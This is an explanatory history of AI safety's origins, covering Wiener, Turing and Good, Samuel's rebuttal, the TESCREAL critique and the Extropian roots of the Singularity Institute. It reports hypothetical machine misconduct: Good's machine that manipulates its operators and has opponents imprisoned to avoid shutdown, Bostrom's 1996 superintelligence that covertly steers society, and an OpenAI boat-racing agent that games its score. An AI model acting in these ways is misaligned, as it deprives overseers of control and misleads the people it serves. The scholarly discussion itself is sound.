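# Where AI safety came from: the dispute over its scientific, philosophical and subcultural origins

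## What is in dispute, and the terms it uses

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. In 2000 very few people worked on it. By 2026 it had government institutes, departments inside the large AI companies and a regular place at the main machine-learning conferences. People disagree about where the field came from.

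Two 2026 publications give very different accounts of where AI safety came from. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence that governments launched at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, begins the history of worry about losing control of AI with Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, whom it calls "foundational figures in computing". *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) follows the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres in tracing much of the AI safety movement's lineage to first-wave eugenics, the campaign of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to improve human heredity by controlling who had children.

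Both histories could be true, because Bengio and colleagues describe when the concern arose, while Silva and Oduro describe the origins of the community of researchers and funders who took it up. Neither gives much evidence of who influenced whom. Bengio and colleagues give the founders of computing one sentence, then skip to the recent gains in capability that they credit with reviving the concern. They leave out the decades in between, when a small number of people worked on little else. Silva and Oduro rely on Gebru and Torres for the lineage. Most of their article is their own survey of conference papers, which measures what safety researchers leave out today, not whom those researchers learned from.

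### What AI safety covers

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of control) and systemic risks (effects on jobs and on human autonomy). The scope has changed since the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second edition dropped these topics to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability.

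Silva and Oduro define AI safety more narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They use this definition because it matches the one that decides when a company must act under its own safety framework. Alignment here means making a system pursue what its makers or users intend. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers concerned interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about the control of untrusted systems, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk.

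Judged only by those papers, the field looks like a branch of machine-learning engineering. That impression is a little unfair, since the classification used only titles and abstracts, and an interpretability researcher may well have loss of control in mind without mentioning it there. Silva and Oduro also observe that the community grew up mainly outside universities, so conference proceedings include only part of its work. But the count does matter to the dispute over the field's origins, because tracing the history of red-teaming leads to different people than tracing the history of the fear of extinction.

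Researchers in the neighbouring field of AI ethics have written much of the criticism of AI safety's origins. They study harms from AI now in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. The two fields share some concerns, but few people publish in both. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics and found that 83% of collaborations were within one field.

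### The movements named in the dispute

Cybernetics, which Wiener named in the 1940s, is the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, as when a thermostat compares a room's temperature with the setting and corrects the difference.

System safety is the engineering discipline that treats accidents as failures of a whole system, including its people and organisations. Its practitioners worked on missiles, aircraft and chemical plants long before anyone applied it to AI. One of its tools is the fault tree, in which an engineer starts from a possible accident and works back through the conditions that could cause it. Critch and Russell (2023) adapted this method in *TASRA* to classify the ways AI could harm a whole society.

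Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* gives examples ranging from indefinitely long lives to new senses such as echolocation. A plain-language guide to the movements from the organisation Globaia dates the word to 1957 and the organised movement to the late 1980s, though Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-politanism* traces transhumanist visions of world order back to the First World War.

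Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism. It began in California in the late 1980s around a magazine, *Extropy*, and later had an email list. Its members were libertarians and very optimistic about technology.

Singularitarianism is the belief that machines will surpass human intelligence, that this will transform the world abruptly (the "singularity"), and that people should work to bring it about and make it go well. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea of the singularity in a 1993 essay.

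The older form of cosmism is Russian. Nikolai Fedorov taught in the nineteenth century that humanity's common task was to raise the dead and settle space. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave the name to a newer form, in which people merge with their machines and spread through the universe. The newer form is the relevant one in arguments about AI.

The rationalist community is the movement around the website LessWrong, devoted to better reasoning and much concerned with AI risk. It has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes. The movement grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, published the essays there that became LessWrong's first content.

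Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. It took shape around Oxford at the end of the 2000s and at first focused largely on charities for the world's poorest people. AI later became one of its main causes, and its donors became some of the largest in AI safety.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its defenders argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so preventing an existential risk could matter enormously. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

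Eugenics was a programme to improve human heredity. Governments ran its best-known form, and many American states passed laws to sterilise people whom officials judged unfit. Some later philosophers have defended a "liberal eugenics" that leaves choices about children's genes to parents rather than the state.

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven of these movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, Gebru and Torres coined the term in 2023. They treat the seven as one bundle. Brennan questions whether the label is informative. Gebru and Torres wrote their paper chiefly about the drive to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do almost any intellectual task, but Silva and Oduro direct the argument at the safety movement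 in particular.

### Four questions in one

"Where did AI safety come from?" runs together at least four questions, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Publication dates settle who first voiced the worry, once the parties agree on what counts as voicing it. Critch and Russell name two writers ahead of any computer scientist: Samuel Butler, who imagined in 1863 that machines might supplant humanity, and Karel Čapek, whose 1920 play gave English the word "robot".

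To show that one thinker influenced another, a historian needs evidence of contact, such as a citation, a letter, a shared teacher or a memoir. An early date is not enough. Without such evidence, two people may have reached the same conclusion separately, which historians call independent convergence. Or a field may have acquired a retrospective canon, a list of ancestors chosen after the field already exists, whether or not they influenced it. Insiders drew up such lists early. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, posted a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, under the name lukeprog (2012), when the institute was nearly twelve years old. Such a list is good evidence of who came first, but not of what the institute's founders had read.

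Who built the organisations, and who paid for them? Charters, tax filings and grant records answer this better than essays do.

It is hardest to establish which motives and values AI safety inherited, because that depends on what people wanted as well as what they wrote, and colleagues in the same office can want different things.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows how the answers can differ. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki, the transhumanist Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The concern it became known for was decades old. In 1965 Good, a British statistician, had written about machines that design better machines and the need to keep them under control. The novelist Vinge had popularized the word "Singularity". The investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan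 Tallinn were key funders of the early field. The institute's first stated purpose was to build such a machine, to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and the wiki records no change of mission until 2007. A historian could therefore write a different origin for this small charity by starting from the warning, the word, the money or the founders' hopes.

The answers also change with time, so an account that fits the field of 2005 may fit the field of 2020 badly. According to the wiki, AI safety was closely connected with transhumanism from 2000 to 2012 and separated from it between 2013 and 2022. Thiel's last donations in the area appear to date from 2015. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, made AI safety a focus in 2016, and in 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI.

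### Five accounts and a timeline

There are five competing accounts of where AI safety came from. In the scientific account, the worry begins with Wiener, Turing and Good and passes into mainstream AI research. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) describe this path in their title, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. In the subculture account, the Extropians and other transhumanists kept the subject going on mailing lists and then founded the first institutes. The ideology account, which Gebru and Torres set out most fully, runs from eugenics through the TESCREAL movements to Silicon Valley. In the philosophy account, moral philosophers, above all at Oxford, made human extinction a serious subject and AI its leading case. In the engineering account, AI safety continues a long effort to make dangerous technology reliable. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces both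 AI safety and AI ethics partly to safety engineering, but traces work on alignment to the writings of Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

Those two names turn up in nearly every version. Roytburg and Miller call both men philosophers and say that AI safety originates with them. *Transhumanism and AI Toward Prosperity or Extinction*, an essay on LessWrong, places them among the transhumanists, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. So some of the disagreement is over how to describe a few people whose importance hardly anyone denies.

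Most of the dates below appear in *Timeline of AI safety*.

- **1951:** Turing warns in a lecture that thinking machines could one day take control.
- **1960:** Wiener publishes "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation".
- **1965:** Good describes an intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to design better machines sets off rapid, repeated improvement.
- **1984:** The sociologist Charles Perrow publishes *Normal Accidents*, on why complex technologies fail.
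- **1988:** The first issue of *Extropy* appears in California.
- **1993:** Vinge publishes "The Coming Technological Singularity".
- **2000:** Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute.
- **2005:** Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2016:** Researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".
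- **2023:** Governments meet at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit; Gebru and Torres coin "TESCREAL".
- **2024:** Gebru and Torres publish their full argument in the journal *First Monday*.
- **2026:** The second *International AI Safety Report* and *Whose Safety?* appear nine months apart.

### Why the ancestry matters to people

Philosophers call a history of where an idea came from a genealogy. Such a history can give a field authority or take it away, and is often told for that purpose. A minister who learns that Turing shared a worry about AI will find it harder to dismiss that worry as science fiction. By contrast, Silva and Oduro trace the field to different origins to criticize it, arguing that safety researchers' neglect of harm to Black people follows from the movement's intellectual roots. Gebru and Torres go further and charge that people building general AI use the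 language of safety to evade accountability.

Between 2023 and 2026 such claims moved from journals into the fight over AI regulation, where most of the audience could not check a technical argument and could more easily judge the people making it. By September 2026 there were enough camps that McQue (2026) wrote a guide to them for the American broadcaster NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, which warned readers not to expect only two sides.

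## The scientific account: Wiener, Turing and Good

According to the scientific account, worry about controlling intelligent machines is about as old as the electronic computer, and the people who first argued for it understood computers well. Alan Turing, a British mathematician, had worked out in 1936 what it means for a machine to compute. I. J. Good broke German codes with Turing during the Second World War and was one of the main users of Colossus, an early electronic computer. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics.

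People usually cite Wiener, Turing and Good together, but their arguments differ a good deal. Turing and Good were thinking about machines more intelligent than any person, while Wiener's main point applies to much less intelligent ones.

### Turing's two broadcasts

Turing raised the subject at least twice in 1951. Turing (1951) gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* as a talk on The '51 Society, a discussion programme from the BBC's Manchester studio in which a panel answered each week's guest. The heretical theory was that a machine could think for itself. Turing suggested that a machine could come to imitate a human mind closely by learning from experience, much as a pupil learns from a teacher. He thought that once this method worked, the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded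 that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control."

The last step is the weakest, because Turing did not explain why the more capable party would end up in charge. The machines might seek control, or people might hand it over gradually because the machines gave better advice, and these are different dangers. He referred the audience to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* and proposed no remedy. Part of the talk was teasing, as when he told intellectuals who feared for their jobs that they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines.

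Turing gave another warning that year, which the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London. Turing imagined people keeping the machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that even then we would feel humbled as a species. He described the danger as "remote but not astronomically remote".

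### Good's explosion and the docile machine

Turing expected machines to overtake people, and Good described how it could happen. In December 1958 Good lectured on the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's simple neural network, at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. The following June, IBM printed a paper from the lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). In it Good wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result could be utopia or the extermination of humanity, and that it was important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

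The mathematician John von Neumann had come close to this idea ten years earlier. In lectures he gave in 1949, which lukeprog quotes, he argued that automata below a certain level of complexity can only build things simpler than themselves, while those above it could each build something more complex, and the process could become explosive. He was describing self-reproduction in general, and Good applied the idea to intelligence.

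The version that everyone quotes came six years after the IBM paper. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, which would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
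4. So people need never invent anything else, as long as the first such machine proves "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step establishes little more than the first round of improvement. If each gain in intelligence is harder to find than the last, the later machines may improve only slowly, even though they are better designers. Good did not discuss this possibility and wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. He was more careful about how anyone would reach the first such machine. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good replied that if someone could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence.

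The condition in the fourth step is odd because Good expected the machine to explain how to control it, which helps only if the machine is already cooperative. In 1959 he had wanted people to give the machines their aim. He gave the condition half a sentence in the 1965 paper, which is long and mostly about neural networks, memory and meaning.

Good began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so that paper was not mainly a warning either. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He meant that the value could be negative, since the human race might become redundant. He also asked whether a machine could feel pain, and whether it would be right to dismantle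 one when it became obsolete.

Over the years Good gave more room to the dangers. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, proposed an association to deal with them. In passages that lukeprog reproduces, Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and argued against the idea that they could simply switch the machine off. The machine could recommend its own operators and see that they were well paid. It could pick older men who did not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned. Good concluded that people should watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians. This answers Turing's off switch much better than anything in the 1965 paper, though few people quote it.

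By 1998 Good suspected that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He wrote this in a biographical note for an award ceremony that year, where nobody read it out. The film-maker James Barrat found the note and reports its contents in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good thought that competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

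### Wiener on speed and purpose

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) appeared in the journal *Science* on 6 May 1960, adapted from a lecture Wiener had given in Chicago the previous December. He began by disputing the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, which many took to mean that people could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

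His counter-example was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit the games it won. Wiener reported that such a program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The programmer had supplied the factors and the method for adjusting their weights, but had not chosen the resulting play and often could not foresee it.

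Wiener next turned to speed. Even if people can always understand a machine's behaviour eventually, they may do so only long after the machine has finished. Human control works by feedback, so it fails when the information arrives too late. An operator may have a working off switch but not know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he receives no signals about where his limbs are.

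Wiener also warned that a machine pursues the goal its makers specified, which may differ from the one they intended. His everyday example is a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock. In his most serious example, which he thought quite likely, armies use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country.

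Wiener combined the two problems in the sentence that later writers quote most. He wrote that if we use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for us to intervene, we had better be certain that the goal we give it is "the purpose which we really desire". He feared the two faults in combination, because the owner of a slow machine can notice a badly chosen purpose and correct it, and a fast machine with the right purpose does no harm. Neither fault requires a machine to be generally more intelligent than people or to have wishes of its own.

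The paper is less convincing where Wiener compares the intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up managing his Roman master, and holds that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. A slave has purposes of his own before anyone enslaves him. The analogy assumes that a machine would have its own purposes too, which is the point in question.

### Samuel's refutation

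Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known checkers program of the time, thought Wiener had drawn entirely the wrong lesson from such machines. He published what he called a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, breakdowns aside, puts out nothing "which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer wrote. He added that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

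Samuel was right that a machine of 1960 had no will and that responsibility lies with the people who write the programs, and he was right to resist talk of machines rebelling. But his reply mostly misses Wiener's point. The bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what the program specifies. Wiener had also already answered the saying about what comes out of a machine. At the start of his article, he argued that a programmer can cause a machine's behaviour without being able to foresee it.

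Samuel's own work is the best evidence for that distinction. In 1959 he reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote the program. Everything in its play followed from what Samuel had put in, but he could not have played that well himself. He also conceded more than he seems to have noticed when he wrote of "subsidiary intentions." A program that works out its own intermediate goals from the one its maker supplied may arrive at some its maker would have forbidden.

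Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

### Who tells this history now

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has done the most to revive interest in Wiener and Turing. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he uses Turing's warning to show that the worry dates from the start of the field, and Wiener's sentence about purpose to explain the problem. Russell calls it the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for. He criticizes the usual way of building AI, in which people write down a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. He prefers machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore ask, learn from what people do and let themselves be switched off. The history supports this technical proposal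 because, if Wiener was right, the fault lies in the design and a better design might remove it.

Some technical papers open with the same history. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, begins with Wiener's sentence, then models the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both players gain from the same outcomes, but only the person knows at the start which outcomes those are, so the robot has a reason to watch and learn before it commits to a course of action.

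This gives some support to the claim that alignment descends from cybernetics. A company that trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers is running a feedback loop in Wiener's sense. The ratings may measure the wrong thing and the correction may come too late, which are both weaknesses Wiener described. However, the similarity between the ideas does not show who had read whom.

Advocates of the intelligence explosion cite Good mainly as an authority, and they often quote him incompletely. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* credits him with the idea and quotes the famous passage, but stops just before the condition that the machine be docile. The omission is strange for an institute concerned with safety, because that clause is the only part of the passage about keeping the machine under control. Barrat points out that people very often leave out the clause, along with the opening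 sentence about survival.

When Luke Muehlhauser posted his timeline of early ideas in 2012, the first response on his page came from Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, who doubted that it had been worth the time. Vladimir Nesov, also a LessWrong writer, guessed that it could at least show a casual reader that such publications went back many decades. Muehlhauser himself thought the history would reduce hero worship and help people estimate how often others reach these conclusions independently.

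Wiener, Turing and Good are weaker evidence than they seem that scientists arrived at the worry independently of one another and of fiction. Turing and Good were colleagues and friends who, according to Barrat, talked about intelligent machines at Bletchley Park, so they hardly count as two separate discoveries. By the three scientists' own account, novelists and storytellers had the worry before they turned it into arguments. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler. Wiener also drew on the sorcerer's apprentice and the story of the monkey's paw, in which a family wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for their son's death. Good remarked that people seldom made his point about control outside science fiction.

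### A record of false alarms?

People who doubt the danger can cite the same predecessors. They can argue that if eminent people have been warning about machines since 1951 and the machines have mostly been useful, the present warnings may not deserve much concern. *Pessimists Archive*, a newsletter that collects old fears about new technology, has called Wiener the original AI doomer. The fear was a familiar theme in magazines even in Wiener's lifetime. Burck (1964) opened the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* by observing that the idea of man-made devices destroying their makers had haunted people since the beginning of the species.

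In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an earlier and calmer paper by Wiener. He wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and had not lived to see that the fears were "largely unjustified". Samuel's view deserves some weight because he had built learning machines and watched the field for thirty years.

But the same comments raise a problem for Samuel. He explains that Wiener was calm in 1952 partly because he believed computers would always be severely limited. Samuel says this belief was wrong, and that Wiener could not have foreseen how fast and complex computers would become. Samuel's remaining reason for calm was that computers had done a great deal of good so far. That was true in 1981, but he was judging from machines that were nowhere near meeting the conditions Turing and Good had set.

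Defenders of the scientific account say that the warnings were conditional and included no near-term date. That is true of Turing, who called the danger remote, and of Wiener's paper in *Science*. Wiener would not even predict when a machine would play chess like a master, and only reported his friends' guess of 10 to 25 years, adding that he was no chess expert.

Good gave dates for his predictions. The website organism.earth quotes him as saying it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he still expected one within a few decades. The first forecast was wrong. Wiener also gave a timeline, estimating in an old press report that the blog Afflictor reposted that robot factories would need 10 or 20 years to become established. In 1981 Samuel wrote that the automatic factory, as Wiener had imagined it, was still "not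 fully realized".

So the false-alarm reading is right about the timetables, and anyone who cites Good as a prophet should also cite the date he got wrong. It weakens the arguments much less, because Good's reasoning about what an ultraintelligent machine could do does not depend on when someone builds it. Time alone cannot refute a warning that has no date, but repeating such a warning for seventy years does not add evidence for it either.

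Wiener's claim about purpose is the easiest of these to test, since it doesn't need a very intelligent machine. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and hitting other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored higher than human players usually did. This closely resembles the victory on points that Wiener described. The experiment supports his claim about purpose but doesn't test his claim about speed, because the researchers could watch the boat and stop it whenever they liked.

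## The subculture account: from the Extropians to the first AI risk institutes

In 1970 I. J. Good called for an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. The Singularity Institute opened thirty years later, without the backing of a government, university or computer company. Two of its founders, Brian Atkins and the twenty-year-old Eliezer Yudkowsky, had met on the Extropians' email list.

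The subculture account relies on connections like this one, and the novelist and journalist Jon Evans makes the boldest claims about them. His seven-part series, collected in *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023), traces rationalism, cryptocurrency, effective altruism and modern thinking about AI to one obscure mailing list of the 1990s.

### From the list to LessWrong

The Extropians' mailing list opened in 1991. Its subscribers discussed nanotechnology, AI, freezing the dead for later revival and copying minds into computers. Some already knew one another through Project Xanadu, an early Californian hypertext project, or through Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of building things with molecular machines. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so the archives circulating today begin only in 1996.

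In 1998 Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student in London, founded the World Transhumanist Association with the British philosopher David Pearce. They wanted a more mature and academically respectable transhumanism than the Extropians' mailing list usually offered. Bostrom wrote the association's introductory guide with help from more than fifty people, and later pursued his interest in AI at Oxford.

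Yudkowsky started his own mailing list, SL4. The name was short for "Shock Level Four", the top level of a scale he had devised to rank how strange a future people could contemplate calmly. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000. That May, the Atkinses and Yudkowsky discussed starting the institute at a gathering of Drexler's Foresight Institute. They founded it two months later.

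Yudkowsky announced the institute's tax-exempt status in a notice published by Drexler's Foresight Institute (*Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*). He listed "Friendly AI", the design of benevolent goals, among the Singularity Institute's subjects, but said its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". It planned to do this by designing a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve itself. In 2001 the institute began work on Flare, a programming language for this purpose, and cancelled it two years later.

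It stayed close to other transhumanists for years and sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's conferences in 2004 and 2005. In June 2006 Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines, argued with Yudkowsky on SL4 over using examples and rewards to train an AI. He also sent one reply, *Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), to the association's list, the Extropians' chat list and a list for researchers on general AI, evidently expecting interested readers on all of them.

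LessWrong grew partly out of an effort to recruit programmers. In 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 readers that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. The book probably became the essays he used to start LessWrong in February 2009. That year the institute described the site as a key place for recruitment, and many of its visiting fellows had first heard of it there. Several larger donors found the institute through a Harry Potter novel that Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010.

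The blogs also brought the cause to people outside transhumanism. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that helped to start effective altruism, received several requests for its opinion of the institute. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) acknowledges that its writer knew the subject only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and a talk with the institute's president, Michael Vassar. In 2011 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky discussed the institute on a call with Jaan Tallinn, who donated to it, and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. In 2012 Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

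Academic AI researchers had taken some notice by then. In December 2009, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky in the third edition of their textbook. This is better evidence of influence than shared memberships because it shows what two mainstream researchers had read.

### The arguments of September 1996

The archived posts show that several subscribers were discussing AI risk in some detail before there was an institute to promote it. On 3 September 1996, in a thread titled *Thinking about the future*, Bostrom (1996) responded to Robin Hanson's suggestion that the police would hunt down any AI that misbehaved. Bostrom agreed that people could switch off a laboratory machine only somewhat cleverer than themselves, but said that transhumanists usually had in mind a machine a million times faster than a human brain. Within a few years, such a machine might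 learn enough psychology and sociology to steer a whole society through suggestions that each seemed reasonable, while looking "perfectly decent". If there were only one such machine and it was malicious, Bostrom thought it could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

Other subscribers replied the same day. Forste (1996) did not doubt that a superintelligence could manipulate people like this. Clemmensen (1996) thought Bostrom's timescale was much too long, because after an intelligence explosion of the kind Good had described, an AI could destroy humanity within weeks if that was its goal.

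Hanson (1996) accepted that a malicious machine far ahead of everyone else would have us at its mercy. He compared this to fears about one person controlling any vastly superior technology, such as nuclear weapons. But he thought that in practice no AI would be very far ahead of the others, "so they can police each other".

Bostrom replied the next day that one machine might still get far ahead if it found a radical improvement to its own design or was the first to use nanotechnology. He added that even if progress was slow, later machines might not keep the first in check. Their builders would use the first machine's discoveries, so the new machines might also inherit its values, and machines that all wanted to be rid of humans would have no reason to stop one another.

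Bostrom also asked how the first machine might turn out bad. Its programmers might make a mistake, or it might belong to a powerful group with bad aims. He also raised the possibility that all sufficiently intelligent beings would come to see that annihilating humans was for the best, and wondered in brackets whether we should then let it happen.

Good had discussed some of these ideas in 1970, including a machine that manipulates the people around it. The question of whether several AIs would restrain one another was a more substantial addition. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky were still debating how suddenly one AI could pull ahead, and the institute later published their exchange as a book.

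The main weakness of the 1996 discussion is that it was mostly about malice. Bostrom allowed for programming mistakes but did not explain how a machine with no ill will might still kill everyone. A later thought experiment, the paperclip maximiser, provided an explanation. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips destroys humanity because it can use our atoms. Bostrom made the example famous. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that at an online reunion of old Extropians in January 2026, Yudkowsky and the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg each thought they might have invented it.

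Many Extropians were unimpressed by the subject. After *Wired* published an article about Yudkowsky in April 2001, Eugene Leitl sided on the mailing list with those who called the Friendly AI project "worthless speculation" and wanted to see running code. Tymes (2001), who had once offered to help program part of Yudkowsky's plan, agreed in a reply, *Making HAL Your Pal*.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

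Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast. In November 1996, aged seventeen, he wrote to a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*. In the letter, *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) complained that the Extropians had talked about making contact but done nothing, and recommended the "far more powerful" technologies for increasing intelligence.

Two years later he and Bostrom disagreed on the list about whether a superintelligence would be good. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and saw no reason why this should become impossible above some level of intelligence. He argued that a machine might know what was right and not care. Bostrom concluded that its makers should give it strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival, and take as many precautions as they had time for.

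Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked whether Bostrom could define "human", or knew everything that would follow from placing a large value on human survival. If the definition was too rigid, the machine might keep people alive forever in torment. Any mistake in its initial values might also grow as the machine became more intelligent. Yudkowsky wanted to build a machine that looked for the correct moral answers, and to trust it to act on them. He thought delay could only make matters worse, and that it would be immoral to make sure the machine was kind to humans.

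Yudkowsky's objection was stronger than his alternative. Like Wiener, he saw that a machine pursuing a stated purpose may produce results nobody wanted. His alternative was a machine that looks for correct moral answers, but such a machine needs some reason to act on them, and Bostrom had just explained why intelligence might not provide one.

Yudkowsky changed his position in two stages, which he described in blog posts in 2008. The first came in 2000, when, as he recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he still expected a superintelligence to do whatever was right, if anything was. He then realized that people might prefer not to be killed even if life had no meaning and nothing was right, and so would have a reason to oppose his project. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, was probably one of them, and Yudkowsky did not want him to fund something he would object to. So Yudkowsky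 began to work out a fallback morality for the machine, thinking he was fixing a small flaw in a sound plan.

By June 2001 Yudkowsky had completed *Creating Friendly AI*, the institute's first long work on the problem. It set out the design features that he thought a benevolent AI would need, and analysed how such an AI's psychology might differ from a human's (Yudkowsky, 2001). *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001), the *Wired* article that the Extropians argued over, presented him as planning for computers far smarter than people. He was still trying to build one, though, and he sent out the notice about implementing the Singularity at about the same time.

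The second stage came in 2002, with help from a science-fiction story that Yudkowsky never finished. Its plot involved a physical effect that forced events towards a narrow set of outcomes without a mind directing it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky explains that he compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw all three as examples of an "optimization process", which steers the future into a small set of the possible outcomes, whether or not those outcomes are good.

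He then re-examined the AI he had designed in 1997. He concluded that, as far as the design made sense at all, the machine would have pointlessly wiped out humanity and turned everything in reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates this to late 2002, when, he writes, "my childhood technophilia finally broke". He decided that he was not ready to write code and would not proceed until he knew it was safe.

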